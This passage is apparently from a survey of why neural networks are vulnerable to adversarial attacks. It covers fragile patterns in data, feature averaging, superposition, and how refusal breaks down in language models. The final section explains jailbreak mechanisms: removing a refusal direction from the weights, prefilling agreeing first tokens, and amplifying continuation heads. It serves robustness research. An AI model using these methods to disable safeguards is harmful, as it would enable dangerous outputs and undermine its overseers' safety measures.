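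The findings on transfer are harder to explain by data alone. Li, Wang and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even when the architecture was the same. The training objective evidently helps determine which of the available patterns a network learns.

Recent evidence suggests that even a single fragile pattern depends on its surroundings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary and a robust network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of them, and only the robust one on 4.28%. When they removed the fine detail from photographs that only the robust network had got right, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right. The detail seems to have misled it. (Some recovery was to be expected,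 because the ordinary network had started with 0% on these photographs and could only improve.)

Zhang and colleagues then transplanted the fine detail from these photographs into others, but the wrong answer transferred only 0.17% of the time. Trimming 2% from the edges of the images fixed about a third of the affected photographs, but others became affected, so the total barely changed. Removing particular bad patterns or images is therefore unlikely to make an ordinary network robust.

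### Robust patterns combined into a fragile one

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment with images filtered through a robust network, and the result points to a limit of the data account. After ordinary training on these images, robust accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training on the original images gave 61.6%. Adversarial bugs don't explain the difference, because only 9.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.1. The new networks seem to have learned fragile patterns again, even though the images had been filtered.

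In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that gradient descent can similarly combine several robust patterns into one fragile pattern in a much simpler setting. Their data are points with d coordinates, grouped in k clusters. The cluster centres lie at distance √d from the origin, in directions at right angles to each other. Each point is a centre plus random noise of about 1 in every direction. Around half of the clusters belong to the positive class and the rest to the negative class. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, half of which raise the output while the other half lower it.

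If d = 10,000 and k = 100, with 50 clusters in each class, a point lies about 100 units along the direction of its own centre and close to 0 along the other 99. A network can be robust here if each neuron responds to one cluster and ignores small values. To fool such a network, an attacker has to move a point roughly halfway to a centre of the other class, which is about 71 units because the centres are about 141 units apart. In general, such a network tolerates changes of order √d, which is 100 here.

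Gradient descent finds a different solution:

1. The weights start very small, so the output is close to zero everywhere and all training points have nearly equal influence.
2. A positive point that activates a neuron of the positive class adds a little of itself to that neuron's weights. Nothing in the labels distinguishes one positive cluster from another, so the centres of all the positive clusters build up in nearly equal amounts.
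3. Every neuron of the positive class ends up with almost the same weights, w ≈ (λ/d)(μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ₅₀), where the μs are the positive centres and λ is a scaling factor. Apart from that factor, this is their average. The neurons of the negative class learn the average of the negative centres.

In effect, this network adds up how far a point lies along the 50 positive directions, does the same for the 50 negative ones, and compares the totals. For a point in a positive cluster, the totals are about 100 and 0. An attacker can subtract 1 unit along each positive direction and add 1 unit along each negative direction. The totals become 100 − 50 = 50 and 0 + 50 = 50, so any further change flips the answer. The length of the whole attack is

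√(100 × 1²) = 10

In general, the averaging network tolerates a change of order √(d/k), compared with √d for the robust network. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that the averaging network classifies nearly all unaltered points correctly, but that its robust accuracy is close to zero against attacks of order √(d/k).

The numbers in this example illustrate only the scaling. The theorem requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which for 100 clusters would mean about 10²⁰ dimensions, along with small starting weights and small training steps. The effect doesn't seem to require such extreme proportions, because Li, Pan and colleagues also observed it in an experiment with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

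The theorem builds on two earlier ones. Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that networks with one hidden layer can become fragile around their training points even when a robust network exists. Frei and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended this to clustered data and to new points from the same clusters. Both results describe the networks that an idealised form of training approaches if it runs forever. Li, Pan and colleagues showed what the neurons learn after a finite number of steps.

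### Finer labels

The averaging depends on labels that put many clusters into one class. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that if each cluster has its own label instead, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier that tolerates input changes of order √d.

They tried the same remedy on real images. The task was to separate odd digits from even ones in MNIST, and the first five classes from the other five in CIFAR-10. On each dataset they trained one network with the two broad labels and another with all ten original labels, then combined the second network's outputs into the same two classes. The networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy on both datasets as the attacks grew larger.

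However, finer labels don't guarantee robustness. Li, Pan and colleagues constructed a network that classifies every cluster correctly but is as fragile as the averaging network. Training with cluster labels avoids this solution only because gradient descent favours the robust one. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are trained on all ten labels and are still fragile. Perhaps even ten classes are too coarse, since "dog" covers many breeds and poses, but the theorem can't show whether this is true for deep networks.

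### What belongs to the data, the optimiser and the network

The averaging depends on the function inside the neurons as well as on gradient descent, so the same optimiser can lead to a fragile or a robust solution. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) studied similar clusters but replaced the ReLU in each neuron with a polynomial version. They proved that the idealised form of gradient descent then finds a robust network.

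Even when gradient descent converges to a robust solution, it can be slow to get there. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) analysed a network with two hidden neurons and two training points, at −1 and +1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0, and training moves the boundary towards it. But after t steps, the remaining error is typically proportional to 1/ln(t), so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and then to a trillion to halve it again. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to converge no faster, but their proof covers only this two-neuron network.

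There is strong evidence that training data contribute to the fragility of image classifiers. The networks trained on shifted labels could only have reached 43.7% accuracy by using fragile patterns that also occur in real images, and such shared patterns explain transfer better than high-dimensional geometry does. But adversarial training on the same images produces much more robust networks, so the images alone don't make a network fragile. What a network learns also depends on the training objective, and ordinary training does nothing to discourage fragile patterns.

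In the cluster model, the fragility comes more from the optimiser. Each cluster's own pattern is robust, and a robust network would be just as accurate, but gradient descent on coarse labels still finds a fragile network. The network's activation function and bugs specific to one set of weights also contribute. The proofs cover only networks with a single hidden layer and very regular data, so how much averaging contributes to the fragility of deep image classifiers is still unknown.

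## Interference between features that share dimensions

A neural network often learns more features from its data than a layer has dimensions. The directions that represent those features then overlap, so changing one feature also changes the values the network computes for others. An attacker can exploit this overlap even if the data contain no fragile patterns.

Experiments on small networks show convincingly that overlap between features can make a network fragile. Researchers are much less sure how much it contributes to fragility in large networks, because they can't yet control the overlap there or measure it directly.

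### Why networks pack features together

A layer with 80 dimensions has room for at most 80 directions at right angles to one another. A network that needs more features than that can leave some out or let features overlap. Overlap does little harm when the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. For example, most texts aren't in French, and most photographs don't contain a dog.

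Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which a network keeps two features in a single number h. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the network stores the difference:

h = f₁ − f₂

A positive h means the first feature is present, and a negative h means the second is. With ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, the network can recover the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and h is 0, as if both were absent.

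Suppose that each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other. Both are then present in 0.01% of inputs, and both readings are wrong on those inputs, so the average squared error is 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002. If the network stored only the first feature and always read the second as absent, the error would be 0.01, fifty times as large. Sharing gives a smaller error whenever each feature is present in less than half of the inputs. This advantage depends on the ReLU, since a linear readout can recover at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

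A network can also fit three features into two dimensions, with their directions 120° apart. It can read any one of them exactly if the other two are absent. But if all three are present at equal strength, they cancel and produce the same activations as an input with none of them, so no later layer can tell the two inputs apart. Natural inputs rarely contain such combinations, but an attacker can look for them.

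### How overlap multiplies an attack

In a larger layer, a network can read a feature by measuring how far the activations extend along that feature's direction. If feature j has the activation aⱼ and a direction vⱼ of length 1, Stevinson and colleagues write the reading as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The product vⱼ · vᵢ is the overlap between two directions. It is 0 if they are at right angles, 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. The sum as a whole is the interference.

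A target feature might overlap each of 400 others by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. According to a formula in the survey by Shi and colleagues, 401 features need about 80 dimensions to keep their typical overlap this small. If four of the other features are present at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel, and the interference is typically around √4 × 0.1 = 0.2. The network can remove that by subtracting a small constant before the ReLU. If all 400 were present, the interference would typically be √400 × 0.1 = 2, twice the target's own activation at full strength, so the packing works only because natural inputs are sparse.

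An attacker can ignore this sparsity. Suppose the attacker can change each feature's activation separately, and an L-infinity budget allows each one to move by ε. The attacker raises the target and the features that overlap it positively, and lowers the features that overlap it negatively, so that every change pushes the reading the same way:

ε + 400 × 0.1 × ε = 41ε

The attack would move the reading of a feature at right angles to all the others by only ε. With ε = 0.05, the attack moves the target's reading by 2.05, which is more than the feature's actual presence would.

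Under an L2 budget, the attacker has to divide the change among the features. The best attack moves each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target, counting the target's overlap with itself as 1. The reading then moves by

ε × √(1² + 400 × 0.1²) = √5 × ε ≈ 2.24ε

Each of the other features moves by only 0.045ε, but together they account for 80% of the shift.

The L-infinity figure is so much larger partly because its budget allows a larger total change. Moving 401 activations by ε each produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 20ε. Many small changes add up here, as in the linear explanation, but superposition also explains why the reading of one feature depends on 400 unrelated ones.

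The formula from Shi and colleagues also implies that, if all the directions have length 1, the typical L2 multiplier for n features in m dimensions is at least √(n/m). A tenfold multiplier therefore takes about 100 features per dimension. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 possible pieces of text from 4,096 dimensions, a ratio that would give a multiplier of about 5.6. The image classifier ResNet-18 reads 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, which gives about 1.4. These figures are rough, because an attacker changes pixels or words and can't set each internal feature separately.

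### Varying superposition in a toy model

Elhage and colleagues introduced a toy network in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) in which researchers know every feature in advance. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a version with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The network compresses an input x, which has one value per feature, into 20 numbers and then tries to restore it:

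h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W gives the direction of one feature. The column's length is about 1 if the network has learned the feature and close to 0 if the network has dropped it. The sum of all squared weights, divided by 20, is therefore roughly the number of learned features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often features occurred. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present in anywhere from 100% to 10% of inputs. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more of them. Gorton and Lewis then attacked each network with a change one tenth as long as the average input and measured how badly the network reconstructed the original. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from one dip. With a different attack, which they calculated from the weights to target one particular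 output, the correlation between the two was about 0.99.

Making features rarer also changes the inputs, so superposition isn't the only difference between these networks. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should make the effect look smaller, because when few features are present, fewer neurons pass on a signal that an attacker could use.

Their second experiment avoids the problem by comparing networks trained on equally rare features. When half of the training loss came from attacked inputs, the networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In the pair of networks that Gorton and Lewis examined most closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Attacked inputs activated many overlapping features in the ordinary network, but in the robust network they activated about as few features as clean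 inputs did.

The number of features per dimension doesn't fully determine how vulnerable a network is. Vulnerability dipped where networks stored features in opposed pairs, like the two features that shared one number above, and rose again as the packing became denser. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others, but they have no explanation yet for either result.

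### Which features adversarial training removes

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same toy network to find out which features adversarial training removes. Thirty of the 100 features had values of up to 6. The other 70 had values of up to 0.2 and stood in for non-robust features, because a small change could erase or imitate them.

Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 features at all four levels of sparsity that Elimadi tested. Ordinarily trained networks dropped no features at two of those levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network drops its fragile features and so has fewer to store. This would connect the interference account to the account based on fragile patterns in data, since a network that learns many such patterns would also have to fit more features into the same dimensions.

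However, Elimadi set the two sizes by hand, and they make the result almost inevitable. When each feature is present in 10% of inputs, the average input has a length of roughly 10, so the attacker's budget of one tenth is about 1. A faint feature has a value of about 0.19 when it is present, which means that the attacker can change it by five times its own size. Storing it can hardly help under attack, and dropping it costs very little. (Elimadi also chose the four levels from the range in which adversarial training drops more features than ordinary training does.)

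The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by discarding weak features, but not whether it does so in real classifiers. The toy network reconstructs its input and has no labels, so its weak features cannot help predict them, as non-robust features do in a classifier.

### Predicting an attack from the weights

Stevinson and colleagues tested interference in classification using an artificial task. Each class has its own group of input values, and the correct label is the class whose values have the largest total. They can therefore recompute the correct label after an attack, and they count the attack as successful only if the network's answer changes while the correct label stays the same. The network uses one linear step to compress the inputs into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and another to compute a score for each class.

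Let E be the weights of the first step and w_C the direction along which the network reads class C. An attacker who wants the network to mistake class A for class B has to raise B's score relative to A's. A change δ to the input raises the difference by

(w_B − w_A)ᵀ E δ

For a fixed length of δ, this is largest when δ points along Eᵀ(w_B − w_A). In the trained networks, each class's inputs enter the narrow layer along nearly the same direction that the network uses to read out that class. The best attack therefore changes the inputs of every class, including classes other than A and B, in proportion to that class's overlap with w_B − w_A.

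In two dimensions, with A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1), w_B − w_A is (−1, 1). If a third class C lies halfway between them, at (1, 1)/√2, its overlap with the attack is 0 and the attacker doesn't change C's inputs. If C lies at (1, −1)/√2, the overlap is −1.41, compared with −1 for A and +1 for B, so the attacker changes C's inputs more than A's or B's. Both networks squeeze three classes into two dimensions, so the amount of compression alone doesn't determine how an attack changes the inputs.

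The attacks that gradient descent found came close to this prediction. Stevinson and colleagues measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. This agreement is not very surprising, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference in scores, and these attacks follow gradients. Two attacks that don't use the network's own gradients are more informative. On the largest network, their similarities to the prediction were 0.79 and 0.55.

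When Stevinson and colleagues gave the layer as many dimensions as there were classes, the network placed the classes at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Robust accuracy fell steeply when they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes.

| Robust accuracy with | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
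| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The extra difficulty of having more classes can't explain the whole drop in robust accuracy, because a network with ten classes in five dimensions reached 87.2%, while one with eight classes in two dimensions reached only 11.1%. Since networks with enough dimensions solved the same kind of task robustly, this is strong evidence that superposition is sufficient for fragility.

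### Shared arrangements and transfer

In the interference account, attacks transfer between networks trained on the same data because the data influence how features are arranged. Stevinson and colleagues propose that training arranges features that often occur together so that they interfere less with each other. The more such constraints the data impose, the fewer arrangements are possible.

Two networks can have the same arrangement even if their weights look different, because one arrangement may be a rotated copy of the other. If Q is the rotation, the best attack on the second network is

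(QE)ᵀ(Qw_B − Qw_A) = EᵀQᵀQ(w_B − w_A) = Eᵀ(w_B − w_A)

Rotating and then rotating back changes nothing, so QᵀQ drops out and the best attack is the same for both networks.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on three kinds of artificial data, comparing 45 pairs of networks for each. When all inputs were independent, the arrangements differed widely and 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes occurred in pairs, transfer rose to 33%. When the classes formed a circle in which neighbours tended to occur together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

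Ilyas and colleagues also traced the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to the data, but they attributed it to patterns that are inherently fragile. In the interference account, a pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class.

The interference account also has to explain why a network trained on attacked images with the wrong labels can learn to classify real images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack towards "frog" works by activating many useful features that interfere with the one for frogs, so a new network can learn something real from those features. This is possible, but they didn't test it. The new network would presumably need a similar arrangement of features for this to work.

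### Interference in image classifiers

To look for the same effect in real classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes pieces of text. They placed a narrow layer just before the output and varied its width. They used the output weights alone to calculate how much each class overlapped with the difference between the target class and the true class. For each successful attack, they compared these overlaps with how strongly the change in the pixels pushed each class's score up or down. They left out the true class and the target class because any attack has to change their scores.

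In one example, an attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as predicted from the overlaps. The table shows how closely the two lists agreed on CIFAR-10, and the networks' accuracy. The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation between the lists | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, images with noise, blur and similar damage | Robust accuracy |
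|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell on CIFAR-100, from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The poor accuracy of the narrowest vision transformer doesn't explain the trend, because the correlation also dropped from 0.80 to 0.33 in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, where accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2% at every width. But some of the correlation is built in, because a network that computes ten class scores from two numbers can't raise one score without moving most of the others in a predictable way.

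Crowding can also develop without a narrow layer. Strong weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, tends to concentrate activations in a few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384 dimensions before the output and counted how many directions held 95% of the variance in the activations. As they increased the weight decay, that number fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference evidently shapes attacks on these networks too, although a higher correlation doesn't mean the networks became easier to attack.

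Robust accuracy was almost the same at every width. Stevinson and colleagues use this to argue against the simpler explanation that a narrow layer makes a network worse at everything. If it did, robust accuracy would have changed with ordinary accuracy, as accuracy on damaged images did.

The same figures also show that removing most of the overlap at the output didn't make the networks robust, which limits how much of their vulnerability interference at the output can explain. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions reduced the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12, yet attacks still removed about 85% of the widest network's correct answers, compared with 80% for the narrowest.

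This fits Stevinson and colleagues' view that superposition is sufficient for fragility but not necessary. They expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and in the wider networks that may be something other than overlap. It could also be overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't control. Gorton and Lewis think an attack can exploit interference at every layer, so that the errors build up. They consider it a serious possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. To test that, researchers would need to know the features of those earlier layers.

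### Measuring superposition with sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of the internal features in a large trained network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations x from a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, using only a few at a time:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each zᵢ is the strength with which the autoencoder uses one direction. Training minimises

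‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. Some versions replace the second term with a fixed limit on how many directions the autoencoder may use at once. The list has more directions than there are dimensions, so it can include overlapping features. Ideally, each direction matches one internal feature of the original network.

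Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on the activations of four ResNet-18 ImageNet classifiers, one trained normally and three trained against increasingly large adversarial perturbations. With the same number of directions per input, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that those networks have less superposition, since activations that combine many overlapping features should be harder to rebuild from a few directions.

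They write that they can't think of another change that would lower the error. One possibility is that robust networks ignore much of the fine detail in an image, so their activations may be less complex and therefore easier to rebuild, even if their features overlap just as much. Shi and colleagues also point out that nobody has ruled out other influences on this measure.

Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked images activated more of the autoencoder's directions. In the last stage of the network, the average number rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under an attack with many steps, but only to 128 under a one-step attack. Such an increase would be expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features. However, attacked images also differ from the images autoencoders normally train on, and an autoencoder may need more directions to describe anything unfamiliar.

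In a preliminary experiment on a different model, Stevinson and colleagues checked whether autoencoders lose the effect of an attack altogether. At each of four layers in turn, they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model still misclassified between 89% and 99% of attacked images, so the autoencoders preserved most of what made the attacks work.

It is harder to know whether the directions are the network's own features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues, who forced autoencoders to keep their directions close to random starting values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

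A different measure based on autoencoders gives mixed results. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculated each direction's share pᵢ of the total activation across many inputs, and from these shares an effective number of features:

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F is 100 if 100 directions have equal shares, and close to 1 if one direction accounts for almost everything. In toy networks, where the researchers could check the answer, F had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

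Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers F in some cases and raises it in others, whereas it should always lower F if superposition causes fragility in a simple way. F often fell in small networks and on harder tasks, by up to 60% with ten classes, but on two-class tasks it as much as doubled. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. When they made the network a quarter as wide, the rise in the deep layers disappeared. They suggest that a network with spare capacity can add defensive features, while one without it has to drop features.

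The two groups' findings may be compatible, because a robust network could use fewer features for each image but a wider variety overall. The reconstruction error depends on how well a few directions describe the activations for one image, while F depends on how evenly the network uses its directions across all images. Neither measures how much the features overlap, which an attacker would exploit.

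F also depends on the autoencoder's settings. When the penalty on its strengths was too weak, F kept growing as Bereska and colleagues lengthened the list of directions, because the autoencoder split single features into several. They therefore recommend using F only to compare networks measured in the same way.

Better measurements still wouldn't establish whether superposition causes vulnerability. Adversarial training changes many things about a network at once, so the finding that robust networks have less superposition doesn't show that less superposition made them robust. In the toy experiments, researchers could test for causation by changing the amount of superposition and measuring vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no way to do this in real networks. Bereska and colleagues propose changing the architecture to limit superposition and checking whether robustness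 improves.

### Tests in language models

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for interference in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. They used features from existing autoencoders, each with a short description, written by another language model, of what it responds to. They picked pairs of features with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions. To test a pair, they added one feature's direction to the model's activations and measured whether the model's next-word predictions moved towards words associated with the other feature.

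The predictions did move that way, and they moved further when the directions overlapped more. This follows partly from the geometry, because a step along one direction is also a smaller step along any direction that overlaps it. The experiment also shows that later layers don't cancel the effect. Gong and colleagues also steered the models along gradients computed from words that strongly activate the overlapping feature. The effect was about ten times larger but hardly depended on the overlap, so interference between the chosen features probably doesn't explain it.

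An attacker usually controls only the text a language model receives. Gong and colleagues therefore put snippets that strongly activate an overlapping feature before the prompt. They also tested snippets based on the two small models on larger models. The effects were weak and uneven. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, science words were among the 30 most likely next words 48.2% of the time with these snippets and 42.2% of the time with random ones. In Pythia-70M, one of the models the snippets came from, the rate was lower with these snippets (23.1%) than with random ones (28.6%).

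Some of the pairs may be more closely related than their descriptions suggest. Gong and colleagues asked another language model to compare strongly overlapping pairs with weakly overlapping ones whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It judged the strongly overlapping pair to be more closely related 64.3% of the time. Some of the overlap may therefore reflect real connections in meaning rather than too few dimensions, in which case a shift in the predictions would not be a mistake.

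These experiments show that overlapping features can influence what a language model predicts. But making a science word slightly more likely is very different from making the model answer a request it should have refused.

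## How refusal breaks down inside language models

A safety-trained language model refuses a harmful request in roughly three steps. Its activations represent the request as harmful, this harm signal feeds into a second signal that favours refusal, and the second signal makes the answer begin with an apology or a "no". A jailbreak can interfere with any of these steps. In several of the attacks researchers have examined, the harm signal survives but loses its influence on the answer.

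After the user's request, a chat model reads a few fixed pieces of text, or tokens, that mark the end of the user's message and the start of its own answer. These tokens have no content, but they are the last the model processes before it writes. Several studies trace the model's refusal decision to them.

### Finding and testing a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the activations just after the request. They ran a model on harmful requests and on harmless ones, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

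r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The result is a direction in the residual stream. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has length 1. To test whether the model uses this direction, a researcher can remove it from an activation h or add some multiple α of it:

removal: h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

addition: h′ = h + α r̂

In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the model's activations whose removal stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests.

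In an invented example with two neurons, the average activations are (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Their difference, r, is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). Removing the component along r̂ turns both averages into (0.16, −0.12). The averages always coincide after removal because they differ only along r. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the model will then comply with harmful requests, so its compliance suggests that later layers need this difference to produce a refusal, provided that the ablation hasn't disturbed the model in some other way.

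Arditi and colleagues also edited a model's weights to remove the refusal direction, which disabled refusal with less effort than retraining. The direction looks like a single point of failure. Removing it this way requires access to the weights, so an attacker who can only write prompts has to weaken it indirectly.

Researchers still use the method, but they don't all compare the same groups of prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts prompts by whether the model refused them, not by whether they are harmful. Comparing harmful with harmless requests can't by itself separate a signal for harm from a signal for refusing, because the two usually occur together.

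### Recognising harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of comparison but measured the activations at two places. They found a direction for harmfulness at the last token of the request and a different direction for refusal at the fixed tokens after it.

To test what each direction does, researchers asked the model about a request in a format where agreeing meant the request was harmful and declining meant it was harmless, the reverse of the usual pattern. Adding the harmfulness direction could make a model agree that a harmless request was harmful. A general push towards refusing can't explain this result, because it would have made the model decline.

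Steering along the refusal direction tended to make the model refuse without reversing its judgement of whether the request was harmful. This result is harder to interpret, since "no" could mean that the model judges the request harmless or just that it refuses to answer. The researchers wrote in the comments on their LessWrong summary that a model steered this way sometimes ignores the question and declines when it isn't given a fixed set of answers to choose from.

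Zhao and colleagues also retrained models to accept harmful requests and found that their internal judgement of harm hardly changed. This suggests that the retraining mostly weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing.

Refusal doesn't depend on just one direction either. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for whole sets of directions that control refusal. They looked for several basis directions b₁, b₂ and so on, all at right angles to each other, such that every combination

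λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with no λ below zero

also controls refusal. Geometrically, such a set is a cone. They tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and measuring how often harmful requests succeeded after removal of each one. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones with up to five dimensions.

This doesn't contradict the earlier experiment, because removing any one of many directions could still be enough to stop a refusal. If removing either of two directions is enough, then neither can produce the refusal alone. (Two directions at right angles may also be less independent than they look, since removing one can change the other in a later layer.)

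Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Refusals based on safety or content policy had similar directions, while those based on missing abilities or unclear requests had less similar ones. Yet steering along any of these directions had much the same effect, making models answer fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that this is because the different kinds of refusal share a core set of internal features, with extra features that shape the style of each.

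### Safety in the first few tokens

The last stage is the start of the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (ICLR 2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that current safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens a model writes. An answer that starts with a refusal usually continues as one, but if something makes it start with agreement, the training has much less effect on the rest.

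A model writes one token at a time, and its input includes everything it has already written. If the first word expresses agreement, it is evidence that the text is a helpful answer, so the model will most likely continue to comply. Attackers can exploit this by writing the first words of the answer themselves, where a system allows it, or by making the model more likely to begin by agreeing.

### The pull towards finishing a sentence

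Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the prompt disguised the name of a weapon and asked how to make one. The researchers used circuit tracing, which breaks a model's computation into many internal features and estimates which features raise or lower the activity of others.

Claude spelled out the name of a weapon before its internal features had combined to represent the request as dangerous. It then began to give instructions. Features for harmful requests were active by that point, but features that favour correct grammar and consistency kept Claude writing to the end of the sentence. Claude refused to give details only after finishing that sentence.

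An intervention supports the first part of this account. When the researchers strengthened a feature for making the weapon as Claude first named it, the features for harmful requests became active and Claude could refuse immediately. The evidence for the influence of grammar is less direct. The traced circuits didn't show why refusal failed to start earlier, and Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. The evidence also comes from only one jailbreak on one model.

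The same pull can prolong a refusal. In preliminary work reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude refused a harmless question about detecting a bomb when the prompt spelled the word in an unusual way. It also wrongly implied that the user had asked how to create one. The circuit suggested that once the opening words signalled a refusal, the model completed the sentence with something bad that it could plausibly be refusing, in this case creating a bomb. When the researchers suppressed the features for refusing, the model named bomb detection instead. They couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

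### Heads that continue and heads that refuse

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for particular components behind this competition. They studied, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue a text.

Researchers ran each model on two versions of a prompt, one that it refused and one that got past refusal. They then copied the activations of one attention head at a time from one run into the other and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Most heads had little effect, but in Llama-2 a few in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27 had a large effect.

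Next they set the most influential heads to zero, one at a time. They called a head a safety head if the jailbreak then succeeded more often, and a continuation head if it succeeded less often. Finally, they multiplied the output of these heads by five. The table shows how often the jailbreak succeeded against Llama-2 on three collections of harmful requests.

| Requests | Unchanged | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
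|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

The effects are large, but their opposite directions are unsurprising, because Deng and colleagues had sorted the heads by whether removing them helped or hindered the jailbreak. The name "continuation head" is also partly an interpretation. It is based on what happens to harmful answers, so these heads might favour compliance in some way that has little to do with continuing text.

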